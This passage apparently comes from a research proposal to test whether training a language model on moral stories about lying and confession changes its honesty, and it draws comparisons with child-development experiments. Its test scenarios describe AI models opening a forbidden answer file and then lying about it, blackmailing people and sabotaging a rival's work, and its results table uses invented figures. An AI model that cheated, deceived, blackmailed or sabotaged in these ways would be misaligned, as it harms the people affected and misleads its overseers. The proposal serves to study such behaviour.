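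The researchers would train copies of one pretrained model on the ten sets, several times each with different random settings, and test them before and after identical post-training. The tests should involve situations that appear in none of the stories:

- **Confession.** The model continues a record of a coding task in which it has already opened a forbidden answer file, and a user asks whether it did. Every model then faces the same question about the same act, as in the Chinese experiment where all the children had peeked. In a second version of the record the file stays closed, to catch models that confess to anything.
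- **Other wrongs.** The model gets a chance to blackmail someone or sabotage a rival's work.
- **Judgement and reasoning.** The model judges new cases of dishonesty and explains its verdicts, and people who don't know which stories it trained on grade the reasons.
- **Understanding.** The model picks the moral of newly written fables. They have to be new because *MORABLES* (2025) found that even large models partly rely on having memorised well-known ones.
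- **Acquisition.** A user asks the model to write a convincing liar, which would show whether it has learned methods of lying that it doesn't use by default.

This example uses invented figures to show how to read the results of the confession test. Suppose the control models confess 40 per cent of the time, and the others confess at these rates, averaged over stories with and without an explanation.

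| What the character does | Honesty pays in the story | Lying pays in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Confesses | 70% (praised) | 55% (punished) |
| Lies | 40% (punished) | 25% (gets away with it) |

Stories about confession raise the average rate from 32.5 to 62.5 per cent, and endings in which honesty is rewarded raise it from 40 to 55 per cent. The Pinocchio version does no better than the control, which would match the Canadian result. But it does better than the version in which the liar goes unpunished, which would match Bandura's finding that punishing an attacker reduces imitation. An experiment with only Washington, Pinocchio and a neutral story would have wrongly suggested that punishment makes no difference.

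If the endings made no difference, models would be copying what characters do regardless of what happens to them, and Bandura's findings about reward and punishment wouldn't carry over. If only the explained stories reduced blackmail and sabotage, that would be good evidence that explaining a lesson helps it carry over to other wrongs. If models from every set condemned lying but differed in how often they confessed, they would resemble the Romanian children, who mostly called lying bad but often lied. A model that also confessed to opening a file it never touched would have learned to confess rather than to be honest.

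The set with the human clerk would test whether the Assistant draws mainly on what the model has learned about AI characters. If it does, the AI version should work better than the same story about a clerk. If the two work equally well, the model has probably learned something about honesty that doesn't depend on who the character is.

Researchers could also read the same four endings to children, with a child in place of the AI. This would add a story in which the liar succeeds, which the Canadian experiment did not include.
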